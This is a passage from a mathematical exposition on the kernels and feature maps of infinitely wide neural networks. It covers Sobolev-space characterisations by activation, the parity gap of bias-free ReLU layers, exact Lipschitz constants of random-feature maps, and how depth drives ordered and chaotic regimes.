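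For inputs with d coordinates, the eigenvalues of this kernel decay like ℓ^(−d−2), as Bietti and Mairal (2019) note in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*. If a kernel's eigenvalues are of order ℓ^(−2r) and none are zero, its function space is the Sobolev space of order r, for any r above m/2.

### The parity gap

The zeros at degrees 3 and 5 occur on every sphere, because max(t, 0) = t/2 + |t|/2. In a network without biases, the terms with w·x sum to a linear function of x, and the terms with |w·x| sum to an even function, one with the same value at x and −x. Every function in the RKHS is therefore a linear function plus an even one. This excludes the harmonics of odd degree 3 and above, which are odd functions but not linear.

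The function x₁x₂x₃ on the unit sphere in three dimensions is a harmonic of degree 3, so it is orthogonal to every linear function and every even function. A bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer computes a linear function plus an even function, whatever its width and weights. The best mean-square approximation to x₁x₂x₃ by such a network is therefore the zero function, even if the hidden weights are trained.

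Random biases remove the gap. A Gaussian bias acts like an extra coordinate with the same nonzero value in every input, so no two extended inputs point in opposite directions. Requiring a function to be even on the higher-dimensional sphere therefore doesn't restrict its values on these inputs.

*Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) works out the parity effect for other activations. Without biases, the even part of the activation determines which even functions a layer can express, and its odd part determines the odd ones. The step function is ½ plus an odd function, so it gives odd functions and constants. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Its odd part is t/2, so it has the same gap as the ReLU. Tanh is odd, so it gives only odd functions. A second hidden layer closes the gap when the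 activation is neither even nor odd, but tanh networks without biases are odd at any depth.

### How the activation sets the smoothness

On the circle, one can see directly why ReLU layers express functions of order 2. Let p(ψ) be the combined output weight of all neurons that point in direction ψ, so that

h(θ) = ∫ p(ψ) max(cos(θ − ψ), 0) dψ

A single neuron is a cosine on half the circle and zero on the other half, with kinks 90 degrees on either side of its direction. The second derivative of a cosine is minus the cosine, so adding a neuron's output to its second derivative leaves only the kinks, and

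h″(θ) + h(θ) = p(θ + π/2) + p(θ − π/2)

If p is square-integrable, so is the second derivative of h. Each neuron has a kink, but h combines neurons whose kinks are spread over the whole circle, so h has no corners. The formula also shows the parity gap again, because its right-hand side has the same value at θ and θ + π. Therefore h is an even function plus a solution of u″ + u = 0, which is a combination of cos θ and sin θ.

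For other activations and dimensions, Holzmüller and Schölpple use the kernel's behavior near θ = 0, where the two inputs coincide. Near this point, the ReLU kernel is (cos θ)/2 + |θ|³/(6π) plus smaller terms, and the step kernel is 1/2 − |θ|/(2π). The smoothness s of an activation is the order of its lowest derivative that jumps at zero, so s is 0 for the step and 1 for the ReLU. Holzmüller and Schölpple prove that the kernel always contains a term proportional to |θ|^(2s+1), and that its other terms are smooth or smaller. The |θ|^(2s+1) term is not smooth at zero, and it sets the rate at which the eigenvalues decay.

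Their theorem covers activations that are smooth on both sides of zero and whose derivatives grow no faster than a power of t. For one hidden layer with Gaussian weights and biases and a finite s of at least 1, the RKHS is the Sobolev space of order

m/2 + s + 1/2

on the sphere, with a norm within constant factors of the Sobolev norm. The same formula holds for the step function with s = 0. For s of at least 1, extra layers do not change the order. When the authors computed eigenvalues numerically on the ordinary sphere, they found the predicted rates. They conjecture that activations with a break somewhere other than zero behave the same way.

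In the table, ELU is t for positive t and α(eᵗ − 1) for negative t. SELU is a rescaled ELU with α about 1.67, so its slope jumps at zero. When α = 1, the slope of ELU is continuous at zero and only the second derivative jumps.

| Activation | s | Functions that a layer with random biases can express | Order for d = 3 | Order for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | Sobolev space of order m/2 + 3/2 | 2.5 | 6 |
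| SELU | 1 | Sobolev space of order m/2 + 3/2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| ELU, α = 1 | 2 | Sobolev space of order m/2 + 5/2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| tanh | ∞ | all polynomials, and only functions in every Sobolev space | none finite | none finite |
| GELU | ∞ | all polynomials, and only functions in every Sobolev space | none finite | none finite |
| Polynomial of degree q | ∞ | polynomials of degree at most q | none finite | none finite |

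For the first three rows, the function space depends only on how the activation behaves at zero. ELU with α = 1 therefore gives the same space as the squared ReLU, max(t, 0)², although ELU grows linearly and the squared ReLU quadratically. For tanh and GELU, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of ℓ but none is zero, so the layer can approximate any continuous function on the sphere. The functions it expresses exactly are all infinitely differentiable. With a polynomial activation, only finitely many eigenvalues are positive and the rest are zero, which increasing the width cannot compensate for.

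### Functions outside the space

The term m/2 makes these spaces small in high dimension. Functions in the RKHS of an infinitely wide ReLU layer must have Sobolev order 2 on the circle, 6 for inputs with ten coordinates and 393 for images with 784 pixels. A single ReLU neuron, like |x|, has only Sobolev orders below 3/2 in any dimension, so it is not in the RKHS.

The weight function u gives an intuition for why a single neuron has infinite norm. To approximate the neuron (w₀, b₀), u must concentrate on a small region B around it, with height 1/P(B) to keep the total weight fixed. Then E[u²] is 1/P(B), which goes to infinity as B shrinks. On the circle without biases, the norm can be calculated exactly using harmonics. Dividing the squared coefficients of the neuron max(cos θ, 0) by the eigenvalues gives exactly 1 for every even degree from 2, so their sum, the squared norm, is infinite.

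As the dimension d grows, the space of a ReLU layer with biases excludes smoother functions of one coordinate. For example, max(x₁, 0)³ is twice continuously differentiable and has every Sobolev order below 7/2, but it belongs to the space only when d is at most 4.

A function outside the space can still have good approximations inside it, but their norms grow as the approximation improves. Bach bounds this growth for even Lipschitz functions on the sphere, using ReLU neurons without bias. A function in the space with norm at most R can approximate such a target everywhere to within an error of order R^(−2/d), up to a logarithmic factor. By this bound, halving the error takes about twice the norm in the plane (d = 2) and 32 times the norm for d = 10.

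Bach compares the RKHS with the larger space obtained by measuring u by the average of |u| instead of u². The weight function that imitates one neuron equals 1/P(B) on a region B of probability P(B). The average of |u| therefore stays at 1 however small the region is, so a single neuron has a finite norm. The norm of a function of one coordinate also no longer grows with the dimension. But this norm doesn't come from an inner product, so there is no kernel, and finding the best function becomes computationally hard. According to *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021), this norm corresponds to training the hidden weights together with the output weights.

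A finite ReLU layer with trained output weights is a sum of N kinked functions. It lies in the RKHS of its own random kernel k_N but, unless the kinks cancel, outside the RKHS of the limit k. Bietti and Mairal warn that finite networks may therefore lack the smoothness that the limiting kernel guarantees for functions in its RKHS, and they suggest that this could make the networks sensitive to adversarial changes in the input.

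## When the feature map is Lipschitz, and its exact constant

Every function in an RKHS is linear in the features, so it can change quickly only where the feature vector moves quickly. The distance formula

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)

ties this movement to the kernel, and Lip(φ) is the supremum of ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖/‖x − y‖ over all pairs of different inputs. Take the ReLU layer without bias, with γ = 1, and two unit inputs 60 degrees apart. The inputs are at distance 1 and their feature vectors at distance 0.625, so Lip(φ) is at least 0.625. Its exact value is 1/√2, about 0.707.

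### From the feature map to the functions

Take any h in the RKHS. By the reproducing property, h(x) − h(y) = ⟨h, φ(x) − φ(y)⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, then gives

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ ‖h‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖h‖ · Lip(φ) · ‖x − y‖

and therefore

Lip(h) ≤ Lip(φ) · ‖h‖

The first step holds for any kernel. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, interprets it as a Lipschitz property: every h is Lipschitz with constant ‖h‖ when the distance between two inputs is the distance between their feature vectors. The remaining step is to compare that distance with the ordinary one.

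No smaller constant would do for all functions at once. For two inputs with different feature vectors, let

h = (φ(x) − φ(y))/‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖

This h has norm 1, and h(x) − h(y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖. If we choose pairs whose ratio approaches Lip(φ), the Lipschitz constants of the corresponding functions h also approach Lip(φ). So Lip(φ) is the supremum of the Lipschitz constants of all functions in the unit ball of the RKHS.

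If Lip(φ) is infinite, the unit ball contains functions with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants, and the space contains a function that is not Lipschitz. The second claim follows from the uniform boundedness principle, which says that if a family of continuous linear functionals on a Hilbert space is bounded at each h, their norms have a common bound. For each pair of distinct inputs x and y, the functional that sends h to (h(x) − h(y))/‖x − y‖ has norm ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖/‖x − y‖. If every h were Lipschitz, these functionals would be bounded at each h, so their norms would have a common bound and φ would be Lipschitz.

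Fiedler asks whether some kernels guarantee a weaker, non-uniform kind of Lipschitz continuity, in which the constants are not proportional to the norm. The argument above rules this out for Lipschitz constants over the whole input region.

### The root mean square slope

For an integral kernel k(x, y) = E[ψ(ω, x)ψ(ω, y)], the distance formula becomes

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = E[(ψ(ω, x) − ψ(ω, y))²]

The feature distance is thus the root mean square of the changes in the individual features. As two inputs move together, each change approaches a slope times the distance, which suggests that Lip(φ) is the largest root mean square slope. Reverdi and colleagues prove this for an open, convex input region under three conditions:

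- Each feature ψ(ω, ·) is Lipschitz with some constant F(ω), and E[F²] is finite.
- At any given input x, almost every feature is differentiable.
- The slopes are measurable functions of ω, so that their averages make sense.

Write ∂_zψ(ω, x) for the slope at x in the direction of a unit vector z. Then

Lip(φ) = sup √E[(∂_zψ(ω, x))²]

where the supremum runs over all inputs x and directions z. The second condition leaves room for kinks. A ReLU neuron has a kink along a whole hyperplane, but if the bias has a continuous distribution, the probability that this hyperplane passes exactly through a given x is zero.

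The lower bound in the formula comes from letting y approach x along z. The squared feature distance divided by the squared input distance then tends to the mean squared slope, since the bound by F² justifies taking the limit inside the average. The upper bound uses the straight segment from x to y, which lies in the region because the region is convex. Each feature's change is the integral of its slope along the segment, so the square of that change is at most ‖x − y‖² times the average squared slope on the segment. Averaging over ω bounds the squared feature distance by ‖x − y‖² times the largest mean squared slope.

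The formula has a second version that does not mention features. Differentiate k(x, y) once in x and once in y, both times in direction z. The result is E[∂_zψ(ω, x)∂_zψ(ω, y)], which at y = x is the mean squared slope. So Lip(φ) is also the supremum of the square root of the kernel's mixed second derivative on the diagonal. For the Gaussian kernel on the real line, this derivative is

γ²(1 − γ²(x − y)²) · exp(−γ²(x − y)²/2)

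It equals γ² at y = x, so Lip(φ) = γ.

The formula can give the wrong answer when the first condition fails. For example, the Brownian kernel min(x, y) is the kernel of step neurons with random thresholds, and step functions are not Lipschitz. A step is flat everywhere except at its threshold, so at any given x almost every feature has slope zero, and the formula would give Lip(φ) = 0. The true value is infinite, because inputs a distance δ apart have feature vectors √δ apart.

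Reverdi and colleagues also prove a one-way result that doesn't need F: if the root mean square slope is unbounded, φ is not Lipschitz. The Brownian kernel's sine features have slopes √2·cos((n − ½)πx) for n = 1, 2, 3, …. At x = 0 every squared slope is 2, so their sum is infinite. The sine features therefore give the right answer, that φ is not Lipschitz, while the step features give a wrong one for the same kernel.

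Older bounds use only a Lipschitz constant F(ω) for each feature, which gives Lip(φ) ≤ √E[F²]. For a neuron σ(w·x + b), F is Lip(σ)·‖w‖ and the mean of ‖w‖² is dγ², so the bound is Lip(σ)·γ·√d. For ReLU neurons and 784-pixel images, this is 28γ, about 40 times the exact value. The bound is loose because each neuron is most sensitive to movement along its own weight vector, and the input cannot move along all the weight vectors at once. For any fixed unit vector z, the mean of (w·z)² is only γ².

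Using this fact directly removes the dimension:

E[(σ(w·x + b) − σ(w·y + b))²] ≤ Lip(σ)² · E[(w·(x − y))²] = Lip(σ)² · γ² · ‖x − y‖²

Hence Lip(φ) ≤ Lip(σ)·γ for every Lipschitz activation σ and every distribution of biases. This is the usual layerwise bound for networks, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the linear part by that of the activation.

### Gaussian weights

With Gaussian weights one can compute the mean squared slope itself. The slope of a neuron at x in direction z is (w·z)·σ′(w·x + b). The second factor depends on w only through ζ = w·x/‖x‖, the component of w along x, which is normal with mean zero and variance γ². The components of w across x are independent of ζ and have the same variance. Writing r for ‖x‖, the mean squared slopes are

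along x: A(r) = E[ζ²σ′(ζr + b)²]

across x: B(r) = γ² · E[σ′(ζr + b)²]

The mean squared slope in a direction at angle a to x is cos²a·A(r) + sin²a·B(r), since the cross term averages to zero. The steepest direction is therefore either along x or perpendicular to it.

The theorem of Reverdi and colleagues uses A alone: Lip(φ) is the supremum of √A(‖x‖) over the input region. (The theorem's general formula for the slope omits the factor γ² in B and so holds only for γ = 1; the proof has the factor.) Whether A is enough depends on the region. Stein's identity states that E[ζg(ζ)] = γ²E[g′(ζ)] for a normal variable ζ with mean zero and variance γ². With g(ζ) = ζσ′(ζr + b)², it shows that A(r) is the derivative of r·B(r), so that

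B(r) = (1/r) · ∫ A(s) ds, with s running from 0 to r

The slope across x is an average of the slopes along x at smaller radii, so it cannot exceed their supremum. If the region contains inputs of all smaller norms, as a ball around the origin does, checking A is enough. Otherwise, one also has to check B.

The error function shows the difference. For γ = 1 and no bias, the integrals are

A(r) = (4/π)(1 + 4r²)^(−3/2) and B(r) = (4/π)(1 + 4r²)^(−1/2)

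For an input of length 1, A is 0.114 and B is 0.569, so a small step perpendicular to x moves the features more than twice as far as an equal step along x. This is because the neurons on the steep part of their S-curve have w·x near zero, so their weight vectors point mostly perpendicular to x. On a ball around the origin, A and B both peak at r = 0, so Lip(φ) = 2/√π, about 1.13. On the half-space of inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 1, using A alone would give a constant of 0.34 instead of the correct 0.75.

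For the ReLU, σ′² is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the distribution of the bias is symmetric around zero. Flipping the signs of both ζ and b then leaves their joint distribution and ζ² unchanged, but turns every active neuron into an inactive one. Active neurons therefore contribute exactly half of the mean of ζ², and half of γ² in the directions across x. Both A and B equal γ²/2 at every radius, and

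Lip(φ) = γ/√2

The layerwise bound, γ, is too large by a factor of √2 because it treats every neuron as active. This gap depends on the symmetry of the bias. If every bias is positive, all neurons are active at x = 0, and the constant rises to γ on a region that contains the origin.

Since A and B are equal, the infinitely wide ReLU layer scales every small displacement by the same factor, whatever its position and direction. In the 60-degree example, the feature map turns the straight segment between the two inputs, which has length 1, into a curve of length 0.707. The curve bends, so its ends are only 0.625 apart.

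For the activation √2·cos with a uniform random phase, σ′² is 2·sin², which averages to 1 over the phase. Both A and B are γ², so the Gaussian kernel has Lip(φ) = γ in any dimension. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) proves the upper bound from the squared feature distance, 2 − 2exp(−γ²‖x − y‖²/2), which is at most γ²‖x − y‖² because eᵘ ≥ 1 + u.

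The table compares the exact constants with the two bounds on a region that contains the origin.

| Activation | Exact Lip(φ) | Layerwise bound | Bound from each neuron's constant, d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias or symmetric bias | 0.71γ | γ | 28γ |
| √2·cos, uniform phase | γ | 1.41γ | 39.6γ |
| Error function, no bias | 1.13γ | 1.13γ | 31.6γ |
| tanh, no bias | γ | γ | 28γ |
| Step | infinite | none | none |

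The layerwise bound is exact for the two S-shaped activations. Near the origin, every neuron without a bias is at its steepest point, so averaging does not lower the Lipschitz constant below the bound.

### What the constant gives for one trained function

A function fitted by kernel ridge regression has coefficients α and norm √(αᵀKα), which is easy to compute after training. Suppose the norm is 10, the kernel is the ReLU kernel with γ = 1, and the function classifies by its sign. Its Lipschitz constant is then at most 7.07, so if the output at some input is 2, changing that input by less than 2/7.07 ≈ 0.28 cannot change the predicted class. The layerwise bound would guarantee only a radius of 0.2, and with 784 pixels, the bound from each neuron's constant would guarantee only 0.007.

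The penalty λ limits the norm before one has seen the solution. The zero function has norm zero and an average squared error equal to the mean squared target. The ridge solution ĥ does at least as well on the combined objective, so λ‖ĥ‖² is at most the mean squared target, and

Lip(ĥ) ≤ Lip(φ) · √(mean squared target/λ)

With targets of ±1 and λ = 0.01, the norm is at most 10, as in the example. *Training Lipschitz Continuous Operators Using Reproducing Kernels* (2022) introduces a class of kernels whose feature maps never increase distances, and uses the regularisation parameter to tune the Lipschitz constant of the learned operator. The method is intended for control, where bounding the Lipschitz constant of a learned controller helps to guarantee that the closed loop stays stable.

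Fiedler leaves open how far bounds of this kind lie above the true Lipschitz constant of a given function. The gap is easy to work out in some cases, and it varies a lot between them. For the Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, two training inputs with kernel value 0.99 are 0.142 apart. If their targets are 1 and −1, any function that fits them has a Lipschitz constant of at least 14.11. The minimum-norm interpolant has norm √200, so the bound is 14.14. The bound is nearly exact because the interpolant is a multiple of φ(x) − φ(y), the function that made the inequality sharp.

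For the linear function a·x in the space of the ReLU layer without bias, the norm is 2‖a‖/γ. This gives a bound of √2·‖a‖ on the Lipschitz constant, which is actually ‖a‖. The bound is much looser for the oscillating function √2·cos 6θ on the circle. With γ = 1, its norm is about 78 and the bound is 55, but its steepest slope is 8.5. The norm adds up roughness over the whole circle, while the Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest point, so the bound is poor for a function that is moderately steep everywhere.

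### Kernels that depend only on x − y

Suppose k(x, y) = g(x − y) with g continuous. By Bochner's theorem, this is the kernel of cosine neurons √(2g(0))·cos(w·x + b) with a uniform phase b. Averaging the squared slope over the phase leaves g(0)·E[(w·z)²], which is the same at every input. So

Lip(φ) = √(g(0) · λ_max)

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix E[wwᵀ], that is, the largest mean squared frequency in any direction. Earlier work had shown that φ is Lipschitz with this constant if the mean of ‖w‖² is finite. Reverdi and colleagues prove that the constant is exact and the condition necessary: if the second moment is infinite, so is the mean squared slope in some direction, and the one-way result applies.

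The matrix g(0)·E[wwᵀ] is also minus the Hessian of g at zero, so Lip(φ)² is the largest curvature of the kernel in any direction at its peak. For the kernel exp(−½ΔᵀΣΔ), where Δ = x − y, the constant is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Σ. If Σ is diagonal and the kernel is ten times as sensitive to one coordinate as to the others, that coordinate alone determines the constant.

The Matérn kernels, a standard family in spatial statistics, have a parameter ν that controls their smoothness. The Laplace kernel is the case ν = ½, and the Gaussian kernel is the limit as ν goes to infinity. The weights follow a multivariate Student distribution with 2ν degrees of freedom. At unit length scale, its mean square in each direction is ν/(ν − 1) if ν exceeds 1 and infinite otherwise. Hence

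Lip(φ) = √(ν/(ν − 1)) for ν > 1

and there is no Lipschitz constant for ν ≤ 1. The constant is 3.32 at ν = 1.1, 1.73 at ν = 3/2 and 1.29 at ν = 5/2, and it tends to 1 for the Gaussian kernel.

The Laplace kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz because its random weights follow a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. When the input moves by a small distance δ, the outputs of neurons with frequencies far below 1/δ barely change, while those of neurons with frequencies above 1/δ can change by their full amplitude. Under a Cauchy distribution, the share of these high-frequency neurons shrinks only in proportion to δ, and so does the squared feature distance, which is 2 − 2exp(−δ), or about 2δ for small δ. Inputs 0.0001 apart therefore have feature vectors about 0.014 apart, or 141 times the input distance. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the feature distance between the same inputs is 0.00017.

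### Inputs on the unit sphere

For inputs of length 1 and Gaussian weights, the kernel depends only on u = x·y, so k(x, y) = κ(u) for some function κ. The squared feature distance is 2(κ(1) − κ(u)), and the squared input distance is 2(1 − u). Their ratio is

(κ(1) − κ(u))/(1 − u)

which is the slope of the straight line that joins the points of the graph of κ at u and at 1. The κ of a Gaussian layer is a power series in u with no negative coefficients, so κ′(u) never exceeds κ′(1) on the interval from −1 to 1. The slope of the line is an average of κ′ between u and 1. It is therefore at most κ′(1), and it tends to κ′(1) as u tends to 1. Hence

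Lip(φ) = √κ′(1)

Small movements from x on the sphere are perpendicular to x to first order, so κ′(1) must equal B(1). For the error function with γ = 1, κ(u) = (2/π)·arcsin(2u/3), which gives κ′(1) = 0.569, the value found above.

For the ReLU without bias and with γ = 1, κ(u) = (sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ)/(2π) with u = cos θ. Differentiating in u gives

κ′(u) = (π − θ)/(2π)

At θ = 0 the derivative of the ReLU kernel is ½, which again gives Lip(φ) = 1/√2. This derivative is the kernel of the step function, because the step function is the derivative of the ReLU. The derivative of the step kernel is 1/(2π·√(1 − u²)), which goes to infinity as u → 1, so the step function's feature map is not Lipschitz.

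| Angle between inputs | Input distance | ReLU feature distance | Ratio | Step feature distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 10° | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.694 | 0.236 | 1.35 |
| 1° | 0.0175 | 0.0123 | 0.706 | 0.0745 | 4.27 |
| 0.01° | 0.000175 | 0.000123 | 0.707 | 0.00745 | 42.7 |

At 60 degrees the step features are slightly closer together than the ReLU features, and the problem appears only at small distances. A step neuron changes its output if the hyperplane w·x = 0 passes between the two inputs, which happens with probability θ/π. The output then changes by 1, however close the inputs are, so the squared feature distance equals this probability. It shrinks in proportion to the angle, but for a Lipschitz map it must shrink at least as fast as the square of the angle.

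The step feature map is still Hölder-1/2 continuous, which Bietti and Mairal prove in their 2019 paper because the step kernel is a component of the neural tangent kernel. On the unit sphere, the step features of x and y are at most √(‖x − y‖/2) apart. This guarantee weakens near the origin, because shrinking two inputs to a hundredth of their length brings them a hundred times closer but leaves the angle between them, and so the distance between their step features, unchanged.

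The sphere formula extends to inputs of any length when the kernel is ‖x‖‖y‖κ(u), with u now the cosine of the angle between x and y. This covers the ReLU without bias. With r and s for the two lengths, the squared feature distance and the squared input distance split in the same way:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = κ(1)(r − s)² + 2rs(κ(1) − κ(u))

‖x − y‖² = (r − s)² + 2rs(1 − u)

The first terms differ by a factor of κ(1) and the second terms by a factor of at most κ′(1), so Lip(φ) is the larger of √κ(1) and √κ′(1). Bietti and Mairal's 2017 paper proves this upper bound for kernels scaled so that κ(1) = 1. For the ReLU, both square roots are 1/√2, so the layer scales lengths and angles equally.

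Sobolev orders lead to the same conclusions. On an m-dimensional sphere or region, all functions of Sobolev order r are Lipschitz exactly when r is greater than m/2 + 1. By the theorem of Holzmüller and Schölpple, a layer with random biases has an RKHS of order m/2 + s + ½, where s is the smoothness of the activation. The ReLU (s = 1) is therefore half an order above the threshold, and the step function (s = 0) is half an order below it. The Matérn kernels have order d/2 + ν, so they exceed the threshold when ν is greater than 1. The input dimension cancels out in every case, so although the spaces of these kernels shrink as the dimension grows, whether all their functions are Lipschitz does not change.

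### Conditions for general kernels

Fiedler works with inputs from any metric space, where derivatives may not exist, and asks what the continuity of the kernel implies. Suppose k is Lipschitz in each argument with constant C. Grouping the terms of the distance formula gives

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² = (k(x, x) − k(x, y)) + (k(y, y) − k(x, y)) ≤ 2C‖x − y‖

So a Lipschitz kernel guarantees only a Hölder-1/2 feature map. This cannot be improved in general, because the Brownian kernel is Lipschitz in each argument with constant 1 and its feature distance is exactly √|x − y|. For x < y, the function of norm 1 that attains this distance is zero up to x, rises with slope 1/√(y − x) until y, and is constant afterwards. When x and y are 0.0001 apart, the slope is 100. The kernel's function space also contains functions that are not Lipschitz, such as t^(3/4), which has norm 1.06 and unbounded slope near zero.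 Conversely, if a bounded kernel has a Lipschitz feature map, the kernel is Lipschitz by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

To obtain Lipschitz functions, Fiedler proposes building a kernel as an average of random features that share one Lipschitz constant, which is then an upper bound on Lip(φ). Features with Gaussian weights have no shared constant because the weights can be arbitrarily long. For the ReLU, weights of fixed length √d·γ give the same kernel and do have a shared constant, but the theorem's bound is then √d·γ, while the exact constant is γ/√2.

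Fiedler also claims that all functions in the RKHS are Lipschitz, with constants proportional to their norms, if and only if the kernel is a sum f₁(x)f₁(y) + f₂(x)f₂(y) + … of products of Lipschitz functions whose constants have a common bound. The "only if" half is correct, because any orthonormal basis of the space provides such a sum. The "if" half is false. The sine features of the Brownian kernel all have Lipschitz constant √2, yet its space contains functions that are not Lipschitz. The proof wrongly bounds the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients by the square root of the sum of their squares, an inequality that holds only in the opposite direction. A common bound on the separate slopes is too weak because infinitely many features can change at once. The sum of their squared slopes must be bounded, and the formula of Reverdi and colleagues measures that sum.

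## What depth does to the feature map

A deep network feeds the outputs of each random layer into the next. Each layer has its own kernel, which depends only on the kernel of the layer below. The Lipschitz constant of the whole feature map is a product with one factor per layer.

### The kernel, one layer at a time

Let H = L − 1 be the number of hidden layers. The first layer has weights of variance 1 and no bias. In every later layer, the weights have variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer below, and the biases have variance σ_b². (Without a subscript, σ is still the activation function.) As before, dividing by N stops the sums from growing with the width.

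Fix two inputs x and y, and let u and v be the sums that enter one neuron when the network processes x and y. In the first hidden layer, u and v are Gaussian with covariance x·y. If that layer is wide, the average of σ(u)σ(v) over its neurons converges to the expected value, as it did for a single layer, and this value determines the covariance in the next layer. Hence

k₀(x, y) = x·y

kⱼ₊₁(x, y) = σ_w² · E[σ(u)σ(v)] + σ_b²

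where u and v are Gaussian with mean zero, variances kⱼ(x, x) and kⱼ(y, y), and covariance kⱼ(x, y). After the last hidden layer, k_H is the covariance of the network's random output. It is called the NNGP kernel, for neural network Gaussian process. With H = 1, σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0, it is the single-layer kernel for γ = 1.

The recursion simplifies for inputs of length 1 if we scale the activation so that E[σ(Z)²] = 1 for a standard normal Z, and take σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0. Then kⱼ(x, x) stays at 1, and a layer changes only the correlation ρ of the two inputs. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, call the function that describes this change the dual activation:

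σ̂(ρ) = E[σ(X)σ(Y)], for standard normal X and Y with correlation ρ

The kernel of H layers is σ̂ applied H times to x·y. For the ReLU, the scaled activation is √2·max(u, 0), which is equivalent to the usual choice σ_w² = 2, so σ̂ is twice the single-layer ReLU kernel.

Two unit inputs 60 degrees apart have correlation 0.5. It rises to 0.609 after one hidden layer, 0.684 after two and 0.738 after three.

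The recursion also builds a feature map. Daniely and colleagues expand the dual activation as σ̂(ρ) = b₀ + b₁ρ + b₂ρ² + …, where no coefficient is negative. If Φ(x) is the feature vector of x before a layer, then

(√b₀, √b₁·Φ(x), √b₂·Φ(x)⊗Φ(x), …)

is a feature vector after it, where Φ⊗Φ lists all products of two coordinates of Φ. The inner product of two such vectors is b₀ + b₁ρ + b₂ρ² + …, as required. For the ReLU, the first three coefficients are 0.318, 0.5 and 0.159, which already add up to 0.977 of the total of 1. So a ReLU layer mostly outputs a constant, a shrunken copy of its input features and their pairwise products. The feature map of a deep network applies this step H times.

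### One stretch factor per layer

On the unit sphere, the Lipschitz constant of a feature map is √κ′(1), where κ is the kernel as a function of x·y. The κ of a deep network is a composition of H functions, so by the chain rule κ′(1) is the product of their derivatives at the point where the two inputs coincide. Daniely and colleagues show that the derivative of a dual activation is the dual of σ′. The factor for one layer is therefore

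χ = σ_w² · E[σ′(z)²]

where z is Gaussian with variance kⱼ(x, x). If χ is the same in every layer,

Lip(φ) = χ^(H/2)

Here the Lipschitz constant of the composed map is exactly the product of the layers' constants, because every layer stretches a pair of points most when they are very close together and stretches all directions along the sphere equally. For composed maps in general, the product is usually only an upper bound, since the pair of points that one map stretches most may not be the pair that the next map stretches most.

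The factor χ can vary between layers because kⱼ(x, x) can vary. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri et al., 2016) reports that in tanh networks the variance kⱼ(x, x) often settles at a fixed value q within four layers, whereas correlations take about twenty. The examples below use inputs whose squared length is q, so χ is constant.

### Order, chaos and the edge between them

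If χ is below 1, every layer shrinks small distances, and the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1. If χ is above 1, every layer stretches small distances, and the correlation between two different inputs tends to a value below 1, however close they start. Poole and colleagues call these the ordered and chaotic regimes. The boundary χ = 1 is the edge of chaos.

For tanh networks with σ_b² = 0.09, increasing the weight variance leads from one regime to the other:

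| σ_w² | Regime | χ | Lip(φ), 10 hidden layers | Lip(φ), 100 hidden layers | Correlation of two different inputs tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordered | 0.70 | 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 1.95 | edge of chaos | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, slowly |
| 4 | chaotic | 1.33 | 4.1 | 1.4 million | 0.26 |

In the chaotic network of the last row, each layer multiplies small distances by √1.33, or about 1.15, so two inputs a millionth apart have clearly different features after about a hundred layers.

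In the ordered regime, a fitted function can still be steep even though the feature map has a small Lipschitz constant, because fitting the data can require a large norm. Suppose two inputs are a distance δ apart and have targets 1 and −1. With ten ordered layers, their feature vectors are at most 0.17δ apart, so any function that fits both targets has a norm of at least 2/(0.17δ). Multiplying this norm by Lip(φ) = 0.17 gives a bound on the function's Lipschitz constant of at least 2/δ, which is the slope any function needs to fit the two points.

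Depth makes training harder in the ordered regime. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues show in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that the correlation approaches 1 exponentially, on a depth scale of −1/ln χ layers. This scale is 2.8 layers for χ = 0.70 and infinite at the edge of chaos. The same factor χ governs the squared gradient as it travels back through the network, so gradients vanish in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic one. In experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10, networks were trainable when their depth was not much larger than the depth scale.

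All of this holds at infinite width. In a finite network, χ is the average of a random factor, and a product of random factors with mean 1 shrinks in most draws. If each layer multiplied a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean would stay the same, but one step of each kind would multiply the distance by 0.99. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates that the edge for a typical tanh network of width N with σ_b² = 0.05 therefore lies at a weight variance about 7.9/N higher than at infinite width. The predicted shift at width 64 is 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. The correction matters in deep, narrow networks. At width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8% of its value at the output on the infinite-width edge and 83% on the corrected edge.

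### ReLU networks: no stretching, but compression

Half of all ReLU neurons are active at any input, so χ = σ_w²/2. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) shows that the edge of chaos for ReLU is a single point, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0. The standard initialisation of ReLU networks uses the same factor of 2. At this point, Lip(φ) = 1 at every depth and for inputs of any length, because the kernel still scales with ‖x‖‖y‖ and κ(1) and κ′(1) both equal 1.

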